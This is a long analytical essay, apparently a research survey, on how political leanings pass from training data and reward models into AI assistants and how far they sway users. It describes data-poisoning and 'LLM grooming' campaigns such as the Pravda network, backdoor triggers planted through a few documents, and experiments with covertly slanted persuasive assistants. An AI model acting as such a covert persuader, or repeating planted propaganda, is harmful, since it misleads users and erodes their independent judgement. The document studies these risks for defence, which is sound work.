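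If the reward doesn't distinguish between two answers, training doesn't change how often the base model gives each one. So a lean in the corpus may carry over to the assistant on subjects the developers never thought about, though they can easily overturn it by rewarding a different answer.

### Reward models bring their own leanings

So far the reward has stood for what human raters prefer. In practice, it often comes from a reward model, which developers build by further training an existing language model on comparisons between answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the original model remains after this training.

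Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends" and "love". In one case, a single developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data, and the top answer was still a form of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. They found the same difference in the base models.

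They then trained their own reward models, varying only the base model and the amount and source of preference data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. It took about 100,000 comparisons to bring the two close together. A reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after that many. A pair from another research group also still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that group's method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

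The corpus can thus affect the finished assistant twice, once through the model being trained and again through the reward model that scores it. Suppose the raters' preferences create a scaled gap of 1.6 in favour of B, enough to overturn a 4 to 1 majority for A. If the reward model has inherited a lean of 0.5 toward A, the effective gap is only 1.1, and A stays ahead with 57 percent of answers.

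Whether this matters for politics is less certain. Preferring words about love or freedom is very different from taking a position on rent control. Llama and Gemma also differ in much more than the opinions in their corpora, so the study can't trace the preference to any particular text. However, Christian and colleagues found that the gap generally widened with model size across 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters.

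### Fine-tuning can change a stance quickly

The best evidence for Alexander's side comes from *Value Drifts* by Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025). They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at intervals during post-training, using 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' answers early in training, and the direction of the change depended on the examples. After fine-tuning on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. The share was already near its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of synthetic examples of everyday tasks, raised the share of neutral answers by 1 point and the share in favour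 of immigration by 15.

Most of WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, so OpenAI's earlier decisions about its assistant probably produced much of this neutrality. A developer who fine-tunes on chats from another company's model may adopt that company's policies without meaning to.

Preference optimisation then changed much less. On a standard dataset, the shifts were mostly under 20 points, though one method raised support on climate change by 27. Bhatia and colleagues traced the weak effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same stance. The reward gap between stances was therefore close to zero. When they built a dataset in which the two answers differed in stance, preference optimisation could change the model's position, though how much depended on the method.

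They deliberately left out pretraining, so their finding that fine-tuning is the dominant influence compares it only with later stages. Their measure also records whether an answer takes a side, but an answer can be slanted without taking one. If an assistant declines to judge immigration but gives four good reasons for it and one weak reason against, a classifier may reasonably call the answer neutral. Waight and colleagues had judges compare how favourable whole answers were, which can detect that kind of slant.

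### From 0 to 100 percent

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mix of opinions directly. They used American survey questions on which the majority view differs between two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats or people with different levels of education. For each pair of groups, they built 11 post-training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on these sets and counted how many of each model's answers matched each group.

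The models exaggerated the political lean of their training data on the questions it covered, whichever methods the researchers used. A model trained on 70 percent Democratic answers, for example, would give Democratic replies more than 70 percent of the time. Some exaggeration is expected when a model always gives its most likely answer, but it persisted when Liu and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind the answers.

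The lean also appeared, though less strongly, on questions that training had not covered. On those questions, it changed with the mix between 30 and 70 percent and then levelled off.

Models that reasoned before answering overshot much less, and their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data. This matters for Alexander's dilemma, in which a system either averages its corpus or works out the question for itself, because these models reasoned without moving far from the mix they were trained on. Far more capable models might behave differently.

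Liu and colleagues then tried to reverse the political leans they had created in their models, which ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of opinions brought every model back to an even split. Preference optimisation on a balanced set left each model close to where it had started, and an extreme model returned to the middle only when a clear majority of the opinions in the set opposed its lean.

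This is because fine-tuning pulls a model toward the frequencies in its examples, whereas training on evenly split preferences leaves its existing odds unchanged.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training strengthens the better ones, was even less reliable. Some of the most extreme models couldn't reach an even split with any mix, because training has little chance to strengthen an answer that a model rarely gives. Leans present from the first stage were also harder to change. Liu and colleagues tried to flip models' answers in five ways, and in all five, models that had leaned Republican throughout flipped less often than models that had started neutral and become Republican later.

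Their last result is that smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs, a process called distillation, picked up the larger model's political lean even though the training material contained no questions about opinions. If the same happens with the synthetic text that many corpora now contain, counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents would miss part of what a model learns.

### Court cases

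*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compares models with both their training data and the public. It uses 32 US Supreme Court cases, and pollsters had surveyed between 1,500 and 2,158 people on each. One case asked whether states could prohibit religious gatherings during the pandemic. The court said they could not, and 77 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats agreed.

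The researchers asked each of eight models about every case 30 times. They also searched five open corpora for documents on the same subjects and had a large Llama model rate how far each document supported the court's decision. They had the exact pretraining corpus for only two of the models, both versions of OLMo, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. Those two models' answers correlated with the views in that corpus at 0.63 and 0.57, but not significantly with public opinion.

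A correlation of 0.63 means that the corpus accounts statistically for about 40 percent of the variation in the model's answers between cases. Other influences, including errors in rating the documents, could explain the rest. Most of the models also correlated with several of the corpora, whether or not they had trained on them. Ceron and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness.

Xu and colleagues also found no significant link between the models' answers and their post-training data, whereas Bhatia and colleagues could change a model's stance with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The two findings may be compatible, because a post-training set can only change a stance if it contains material on the subject, and Olmo 3's fine-tuning data had very little political content. If OLMo's data was similar, few examples would have been about the death penalty or voting rights, and post-training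 would have done little to change the base model's lean.

### Fitting the results together

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how much text each team changed, and when.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Share of that stage | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues | Chinese news, in extra pretraining | All of it | 13 billion parameters |
| Tice and colleagues | Text on AI conduct, in pretraining and midtraining | About 1% | 6.9 billion |
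| Bhatia and colleagues | Example answers and preferences, in post-training | All of it | 8 billion |
| Liu and colleagues | Survey opinions, in post-training | All of it | 8 billion |

Whoever controls an entire training stage can change a small model's answers, and the change is larger if no later training counteracts it. Only Tice and colleagues showed a lasting effect from a small share of a large corpus, and their documents all presented the same view of a narrow subject.

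A modest change in the corpus would probably have little effect on an assistant's default stance on abortion or gun control, where text is plentiful and companies have policies. It could still affect which arguments the assistant can present best.

Chinese politics is harder to explain if post-training settles everything. Companies know the topic is sensitive, yet the gap between languages has lasted through at least two years of new models. Perhaps they do most of their post-training in English, or train models to sound balanced without checking whether the answers are equally favourable in each language. Either would leave the reward gap near zero in the context where state media is most common.

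The shopkeeper's high street is at the other extreme. Later training is unlikely to correct any lean the model has about it, whether that lean came from a handful of pages about the street or from what people say about high streets in general.

Making models larger doesn't appear to solve the problem. The gap between languages was wider in the larger models that Waight and colleagues tested, and the difference between Llama and Gemma generally grew with size. But the larger models in these comparisons also differed in their data and post-training, so neither result isolates the effect of size.

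### The missing experiment

None of these teams pretrained a model from scratch on different mixes of political opinion. Tice and colleagues did the equivalent for AI conduct. Each version took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, and the model was far smaller than those people use. No frontier developer has published such a comparison for its own models.

The effect of modern post-training is just as uncertain. Leading developers now put their models through long reinforcement learning on mathematics, software and other tasks with answers that a program can check. That training might weaken a political lean, leave it unchanged or strengthen it by accident. Liu and colleagues rewarded models for opinions rather than for solving equations, so their results give only a hint of what this training does.

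A developer could learn a good deal without repeating a whole pretraining run. It could repeat the last 1 percent of a base model's training with two different mixes of opinion, then put both versions through its normal post-training. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from a change that late. The developer could then compare the two assistants in several languages, on subjects its rules cover and subjects they don't, to see where the difference survived.

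## Whether a model's leanings change what people think and decide

Even if a developer ran that comparison and found that a lean from the corpus had survived into the finished assistant, society would have little reason to care unless the lean changed what somebody thought or did. An assistant that leans toward closing the high street might persuade the councillor when she asks about it. It might fill the report she drafts with reasons for closing, whatever her own view. Or she might let it score the residents' objections and approve the result.

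Researchers have tested versions of all three. But in the largest experiments they told the model which side to argue, whereas a leaning that a model picks up from its training data involves no such instruction.

### When researchers tell a model to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 models about a political issue, for nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be persuasive moved people's agreement with a statement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. In the one experiment with a follow-up, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

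Model size and personalization affected persuasion less than many people fear. Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive, and tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

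The amount of text a model writes seems to matter a great deal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The models still won by 4.6 points. But the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it had no advantage over debaters who had since had extra coaching.

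Models can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), nearly 15,000 UK adults could sign a real petition after a conversation. Talking to a model instructed to persuade them raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A model could therefore affect a campaign by getting one side's supporters to act, without changing anybody's mind.

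These results show what a company, party or government could do by making an assistant favor one side. The researchers also paid people to finish the conversations, and a company can't count on its users to do that.

### When nobody tells it to

The best-known early test of whether a model's own lean sways people is *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter and colleagues, 2024), in which voters discussed politics with several models before the 2024 US election. The study found that the conversations moved voters toward Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points according to Stray. The researchers had not told the models to persuade, but had asked them to include their "own subjective thoughts", which many current assistants leave out.

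Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, ran a stricter test, which they have since updated with newer models. For gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, they picked the models whose survey answers leaned furthest in each direction. Some conversations began with a hidden instruction to argue the model's side. In others, the model only had to stay on topic and behave naturally. After three minutes of conversation, each of the 1,523 American participants said whether they supported or opposed a policy proposal.

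The instruction to argue added 10.6 percentage points to the effect. Without it, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from nothing.

That is the most direct evidence against worrying about default leanings, but it has limits. The smallest effect the team had registered as meaningful converts to about 4 percentage points, and the margin of error allows for a real effect of roughly 1.4 points. The models' leanings were also measured with survey questions that they answered while playing a voter. They may not have shown those leanings in ordinary conversation, in which case the participants were never exposed to them.

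A lean can also affect people who aren't asking about politics. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans accurate summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Some people read Wikipedia's version and others read one by GPT-4o. On related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, readers of the default GPT-4o summaries were 0.1 points more liberal on a five-point scale than Wikipedia's readers. Summaries with a deliberately liberal framing had about twice the effect.

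This is weak evidence. The default summaries had no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. The study also covered only two events and one ageing model, and it measured opinions straight after reading. Wikipedia isn't necessarily the neutral version, either. But the situation is realistic, since someone looking up a strike isn't watching for attempts to persuade them.

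Chatbots can also inform people. In trials with 2,858 people in the UK, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that people gained about as much political knowledge from a chatbot as from searching the web (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that this held for all four political issues tested, even when researchers told the chatbots to be more persuasive. A gain in knowledge doesn't rule out a slant, because the true things a person learns can all favour the same side.

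### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

All of these experiments gave people a political text or conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a working assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks of ordinary use, some of them got a version with hidden instructions. It argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

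Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. Another group used the normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

This is partly because the subject seldom came up. The slanted assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home screen. But even among people who did get the argument, views shifted by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The remarks were typically about 50 words long and came in the middle of conversations about something else.

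Users of the slanted version rated it as somewhat more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it about as much as other users trusted theirs.

The experiment covered a single policy, whereas a lean from training data could cover housing, schools and policing at once and last for years. Effects can also last for weeks when people do discuss a subject. In an earlier part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with an assistant that praised it, and about 60 percent of the resulting shift remained three weeks later. Still, the experiment is the best evidence so far about everyday use, and it suggests that quiet persuasion in conversation is weak.

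### Help with writing

People ask assistants for help with writing far more often than for political advice, and the assistant's words then appear under the user's name. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

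*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people, in which an AI assistant suggested ways to complete participants' sentences. Their attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. As in most of the conversation experiments, the researchers had deliberately biased the assistant.

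*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for this. People accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. Suppose the councillor has no firm view and her assistant offers five reasons to close the high street. She rejects three as silly and keeps the two she believes, but her report never mentions deliveries because nothing prompted her to think of them.

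A model trained on many arguments for closing streets and few against could make suggestions as one-sided as those of a model instructed to favor closing them. This follows from how the effect seems to work, but the experiments used deliberately biased assistants, so they didn't test it.

Writers also correct a model's text less than one might hope. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their opinions on political propositions, and a model turned each opinion into a paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraphs to reflect their views, but they changed only 23 percent of them, mostly in small ways. The small number of edits might mean the paragraphs were accurate, but the researchers concluded that such help distorts how readers see the writers and their opinions.

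The clearest evidence about models' default behaviour comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, by Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026). They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a model. The share of essays that took no side was 69 percent higher among people who left much of the writing to the model than among people who had no model. But the heavy users had chosen to rely on it, and may have cared less about the question to begin with.

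A second test avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with an expert's comments on each. The students' own revisions had changed the essays slightly and in different directions. When models from three companies revised the same drafts using the same comments, they changed the essays much more and shifted them toward support for self-driving cars. Sometimes a model altered the conclusion even when the researchers had asked it only to fix the grammar.

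This loss of variety goes beyond opinions. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that style is becoming more uniform on Reddit and in scientific writing. They also cite studies in which models asked to speak for a group captured its average opinion but not the range of opinions within it. A council that asks for comments and receives two hundred letters giving the same four reasons learns less than it would expect from that many letters, even if every writer is sincere.

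### Models in real decisions

Effects on decisions are harder to study because a model can change an outcome through its errors as well as its values. If it ranks a job applicant low for a five-year gap in employment, it may be predicting her performance badly, or it may be making a value judgment by giving little weight to the years she spent caring for a parent.

Dividing a budget is a cleaner test because it has no correct answer. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people divided money among four areas of government, discussed the division with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, and then submitted a final version. The biased models influenced their decisions, but the researchers had instructed the models to lean that way, and the budget was only an exercise.

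Academic peer review is a real example. ICLR, a major machine learning conference, forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI, but detection software classified 21 percent of the 75,000 reviews for its 2026 meeting as machine-written. Abdulhai and colleagues compared one human review and one model review for each of about 9,000 papers. The models' scores were one point higher on average, and their reviews focused less on a paper's clarity and significance and more on whether others could reproduce and scale up the work.

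Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences between papers can't explain the gap. It looks like a difference in what the reviewers valued, though flattery may account for part of the extra point, and reviewers who delegate their reviews may be more lenient to begin with. The scores are advice to the senior scientists who run the process, so the comparison doesn't show how many papers were accepted because of the higher scores.

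Hiring managers, benefits officers and judges make decisions that greatly affect people. A good experiment would give them all the same case files and give each of them one of two models. The models would agree about the facts but differ in their values, such as how they weigh the risk of fraud against hardship. If decisions differed between the two groups, the models' values would be the likely reason.

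The effect also depends on how an institution combines individual judgements. *Generative AI voting* simulated AI representatives voting on people's behalf in US elections and in a city's vote on local projects, and concludes that fair methods of collective choice are resilient to the models' biases. That is encouraging for votes, but usually only one official decides a benefits claim, so there are no other judgements to combine with theirs.

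### Reasons to expect small effects

One reason to doubt that a model's leanings have much influence is that people rarely discuss politics with an assistant. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. A broader category of politics, public policy and social issues made up 5.75 percent. Even political conversations are mostly practical. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that finding information, writing and handling documents account for 89.5 percent of what users ask for in them. But an assistant that helps with writing can still shape an argument, even if no one starts a debate.

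Users can also steer a model's answers. The shopkeeper can ask for the case against closing the street, and Pradhan and colleagues found that current models will argue it at nearly full strength. People who suspect a slant are also harder to persuade. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. The model was less persuasive to those who had first read a warning that its training data favoured sources from the other party. Publishing what a corpus contains might therefore weaken its influence, though it might also make people dismiss good arguments.

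Competition between models should help as well, if they lean in different directions. Aldahoul and colleagues put 883 real political questions to five recent models. Three other models then judged these answers and the original answers from older GPT models. Most answers were neutral, but liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for each of the five recent models and for the older GPT models, by 6 to 24 percentage points. Grok had the largest share of conservative answers, 13 percent, but still gave more liberal answers than conservative ones. The judges agreed only moderately and may share the lean they were judging, so the exact margins are uncertain. Users seem able to choose how far their assistant leans, but have much less choice of direction.

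Another objection is that some persuasion is good. Stray argues that if people moved toward Biden because they heard better arguments, the shift may have been legitimate. The finding that models persuade mainly with facts supports this view, but the models also became less accurate, which counts against it. A fair test would be whether people keep their new opinion after hearing the other side's best facts.

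### Many users and few models

A small push can still matter if everyone gets the same one. Suppose 10,000 voters each have a different adviser, such as a neighbour or a local newspaper, and each adviser shifts their voter's opinion by about one percentage point in a random direction. The shifts nearly cancel, so the average opinion typically moves by about 1/√10,000, or 0.01 points. If all 10,000 voters instead ask the same model, and it shifts each of them by one point in the same direction, the average opinion moves by the full point.

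Several models would cancel each other only as far as their leanings were independent. With n equally popular models whose leanings have a correlation of ρ, the typical overall push is

√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n) points.

| Number of models | Independent leanings | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the push would never fall below 0.71 points, however many competitors there were. The true correlation is unknown, but the answers that Aldahoul and colleagues collected lean in the same direction, which suggests that it isn't zero.

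If half of all voters used these models and 0.7 percent of those users switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two candidates would change by 0.7 points, since each switch changes the gap by two votes. That could decide a very close election, but would not change the result of most.

However, this argument works only if models shift users' views to begin with. In conversation, the best estimate of that effect for a model without instructions is about zero, which doesn't add up to a large effect even across a billion users. The argument is stronger for writing, because models from three companies, given no political instructions, all moved the same essays in a similar direction.

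### Could early values last?

Current models help train later ones, which is partly why Gwern expects early writing to have lasting influence. Some people fear the same process could end in value lock-in, where one set of values persists for a very long time because nobody remains able or willing to change it.

A model's leaning could pass directly to another model, as Liu and colleagues found when they trained small models on a larger one's output. It could also pass through people. Sourati and colleagues describe a loop in which models shape how people write, and later models learn from that writing.

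*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested how people respond to a biased AI. People judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they changed their own 33 percent of the time. People may defend their moral opinions more firmly than a quick impression of a face, so the effect on values could be smaller.

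Whether a lean lasts depends on how much of it each generation of models inherits. If each model keeps a fraction r of its predecessor's lean, rⁿ of the original remains after n generations. If r is 0.5, only 3 percent is left after five generations, but if r is 0.9, 59 percent is left after five and 35 percent after ten. The lean lasts indefinitely only if r is 1 or more and developers don't reset it.

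Developers can currently change a model's political lean through post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three base models with the assistants made from them. On survey questions, the base models were mostly near the political centre, and post-training moved all three close to the average strong Democrat. Developers could presumably move the lean back too. The result also suggests that post-training affects this particular lean more than the corpus does.

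New human writing can also change the course of a lean, as it did in the chains of models that Kovač and colleagues trained.

The pro-government lean that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese-language answers has lasted through several generations of models. This does not by itself show lock-in, because Chinese newspapers still publish government-scripted articles, and each new model can learn the lean from them. Its persistence would show that new models inherit the lean from earlier ones only if those articles had stopped.

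Researchers could test for lock-in by starting two families of models with opposite leanings and training each new generation partly on the previous one's output. Both families would get the same new human text and the same post-training. If the difference between the families shrank with each generation, that would be evidence against lock-in. If it held steady or grew, even after the researchers tried to reverse it, the worry about lock-in would be much better founded.

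Outside the laboratory, the warning signs would be AI systems that write their successors' rules and choose their successors' training data without people checking the results. A gradual change in what people want would be harder to detect, because people who had absorbed a model's values would see no reason to correct the model. Regular surveys would provide a comparison for as long as they could include enough people who seldom use AI.

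## Who can tilt a corpus, and who has a say in it

Governments and companies have good reason to want AI models to favor them, and many can publish far more text than any individual. Gwern and Silverbook openly explain what they write for models and why, but some much larger campaigns hide who runs them.

### The Pravda network

The best-documented campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. VIGINUM, the French government's disinformation watchdog, exposed it in 2024 and traced it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. According to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, the network automatically translates articles from Russian outlets such as TASS and RT, along with posts from Telegram channels, into more than 80 languages and publishes them on more than 150 sites.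 The EU sanctioned Tigerweb and its founder in 2025, but the sites stayed online.

In February 2026, for example, twenty of the sites reported that Ukraine's president had phoned the Belgian prime minister and called the situation at the front catastrophic. The story came from a Belgian radio station that mostly covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and it probably never happened.

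Estimates of the network's size vary. ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro Russia Pravda network* counts 5.8 million articles on 87 sites since 2014, while other researchers put the output for 2024 alone at 3.6 million. Site counts probably differ partly because some researchers count subdomains separately. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

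Researchers infer from this volume that the network is writing for machines. Leaked documents give more direct evidence about a different Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency. According to InternetUA's summary (2026) of a Bloomberg investigation, the agency planned websites resembling Wikipedia to influence both search engines and chatbots. One proposal, aimed at Germany, called for about 200,000 web pages. The known results are much smaller than the plans. At least three of the Wikipedia-like sites went online before their host blocked them.

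In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported that Common Crawl, a widely used source of training data, had archived about 40,000 of the Pravda network's English pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all 40,000 had been in a single monthly crawl, which has roughly two billion pages, they would have made up one page in 50,000. They are a tiny share of the web's pages about the war in Ukraine, but they could be most of the pages about a story that only the network publishes.

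The audit doesn't quite support DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised", because developers discard most of what Common Crawl collects, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of these pages they kept. DFRLab also couldn't test whether a model had memorised the pages, because it used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, and most of the network's articles are newer than that model's training data.

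Tests with older propaganda gave mixed results. The model could complete an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or they may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to memorise them.

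### Training or live search?

Many assistants search the web while they answer, so a page can affect an answer even if no model has trained on it. This makes it hard to tell what the Pravda network has achieved. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. The company argues in Lawfare that some such failures are accidental, while others result from deliberate attempts to corrupt the models, which it calls "LLM grooming".

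*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots, repeating them in two countries and collecting 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited the network. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones, and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

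All but a few of the 34 answers that cited the network were responses to questions about very specific claims that reputable outlets hadn't covered. The researchers call such gaps data voids. They argue that if the grooming theory were right, the chatbots would also have cited the network when asked about well-known claims. The chatbots seemed to cite it because their searches found nothing better.

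GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports an October 2026 test that covered only data voids. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but hardly anywhere else. Both models repeated the claims in about 70 percent of answers. Many of those answers added a caveat, but about a third of all Mistral's answers and about a fifth of all Claude's presented the claim as true.

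One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Asked eight times, Mistral sometimes answered yes, sometimes attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, and sometimes found no evidence for it.

The gap between 5 and 70 percent comes largely from the choice of questions, though the studies also tested different models and GDI counted claims that a model repeated with a caveat. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users see propaganda, since few people ask about Volnoye. A July 2026 study by the think tank Demos, which InternetUA (2026) summarises, found a rate between the two. About one in six of its 3,000 answers supported or amplified claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, and 52 percent rejected them outright.

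The network could be trying to manipulate models even if the problem is a data void, because anyone who invents a story creates a subject that no reputable outlet has covered and can then fill the gap. The dispute involves two separate questions, what the network intends and how its pages reach an answer. The network may well intend to influence training, but live search is the better-supported explanation for most of the answers in these tests. The best evidence that governments affect models through training is still Waight and colleagues' work on ordinary state media.

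An assistant can stop consulting a website immediately, but removing the site's pages from a corpus helps only the next model. Even blocking sites may not be enough. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, they appeared in the search results for 1 of 34 answers, compared with 30 without the list. But the model agreed with the claim in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show any difference. Perhaps other sites had repeated the same stories.

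Adding sources can make a model's answers more consistent across languages. Li and colleagues let four older models consult state media before saying which country a disputed territory belonged to. The answers varied less between languages when the models could read state media from every country claiming the territory than when they could read it from only one. But the answers didn't become more accurate. In half of the settings with state media, the models agreed with Wikipedia less often than without any search.

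### Other governments

Like Russia, Israel has paid for this kind of influence. In September 2025 it hired Brad Parscale, who had managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, to run an online publicity campaign. Parscale's team built nine websites to make AI systems portray Israel more favourably, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). His contract promised content that would "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

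The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the contract at $46.5 million and reports that most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month. The money also pays for other work, reportedly including advertising and text messages. Parscale told the Washington Examiner (*Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*) that he had disclosed everything in his foreign-agent filings. That is more open than the Pravda network, but visitors to the sites are unlikely to have read the filings.

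It isn't clear whether the campaign works. Parscale's team says popular AI systems have used its material but has published no data. The Quincy Institute says the campaign is working, citing experts who reviewed an analysis by the news site Drop Site. When Axios searched ChatGPT using language from one of the websites, the answer cited none of the campaign's sites, but one search is weak evidence. The technical firm behind the sites says it is trying to get them retrieved when people ask questions, so it too seems to be aiming mainly at live search.

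Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, distributes Chinese state media under other names. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had archived many of the group's pages without any article text because of how the sites were built. Common Crawl did capture the text of the group's paid press releases, and Llama could reproduce one about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary almost word for word. Whether propaganda reaches a model can depend on accidents of web design.

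Openly state-run outlets supply far more text than these campaigns. In FineWeb's English crawls from 2013 to 2025, Li and colleagues counted 15.7 million pages from American state media, 8.3 million from Russia, 6.4 million from the United Kingdom, 3.6 million from Qatar and 2.4 million from China. An article archived in several crawls was counted each time. All the British pages came from editorially independent outlets, while all the Russian pages came from controlled ones. But every government on the list has helped fund text that models learn from.

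### A hidden trigger and a broad opinion

Researchers have found that a small number of documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, even one with a very large training corpus. Changing a model's opinions through propaganda is a very different task, though people often cite this finding as proof that it is easy. A planted behaviour usually depends on a phrase that hardly appears anywhere else, so almost no other text teaches the model to respond to it differently. New opinions about the war in Ukraine, however, have to compete with those already in millions of documents.

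Later training can also weaken an opinion that a model picked up in pretraining. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted text could make small models favour one company over its competitor. The highest dose of planted text moved the base models' preferences by about 19 percentage points, but after ordinary fine-tuning, less than 3 points remained in the two largest models. Those had at most 1.3 billion parameters, so the result is only suggestive for commercial systems. It does fit the evidence that developers can change a model's stance after pretraining.

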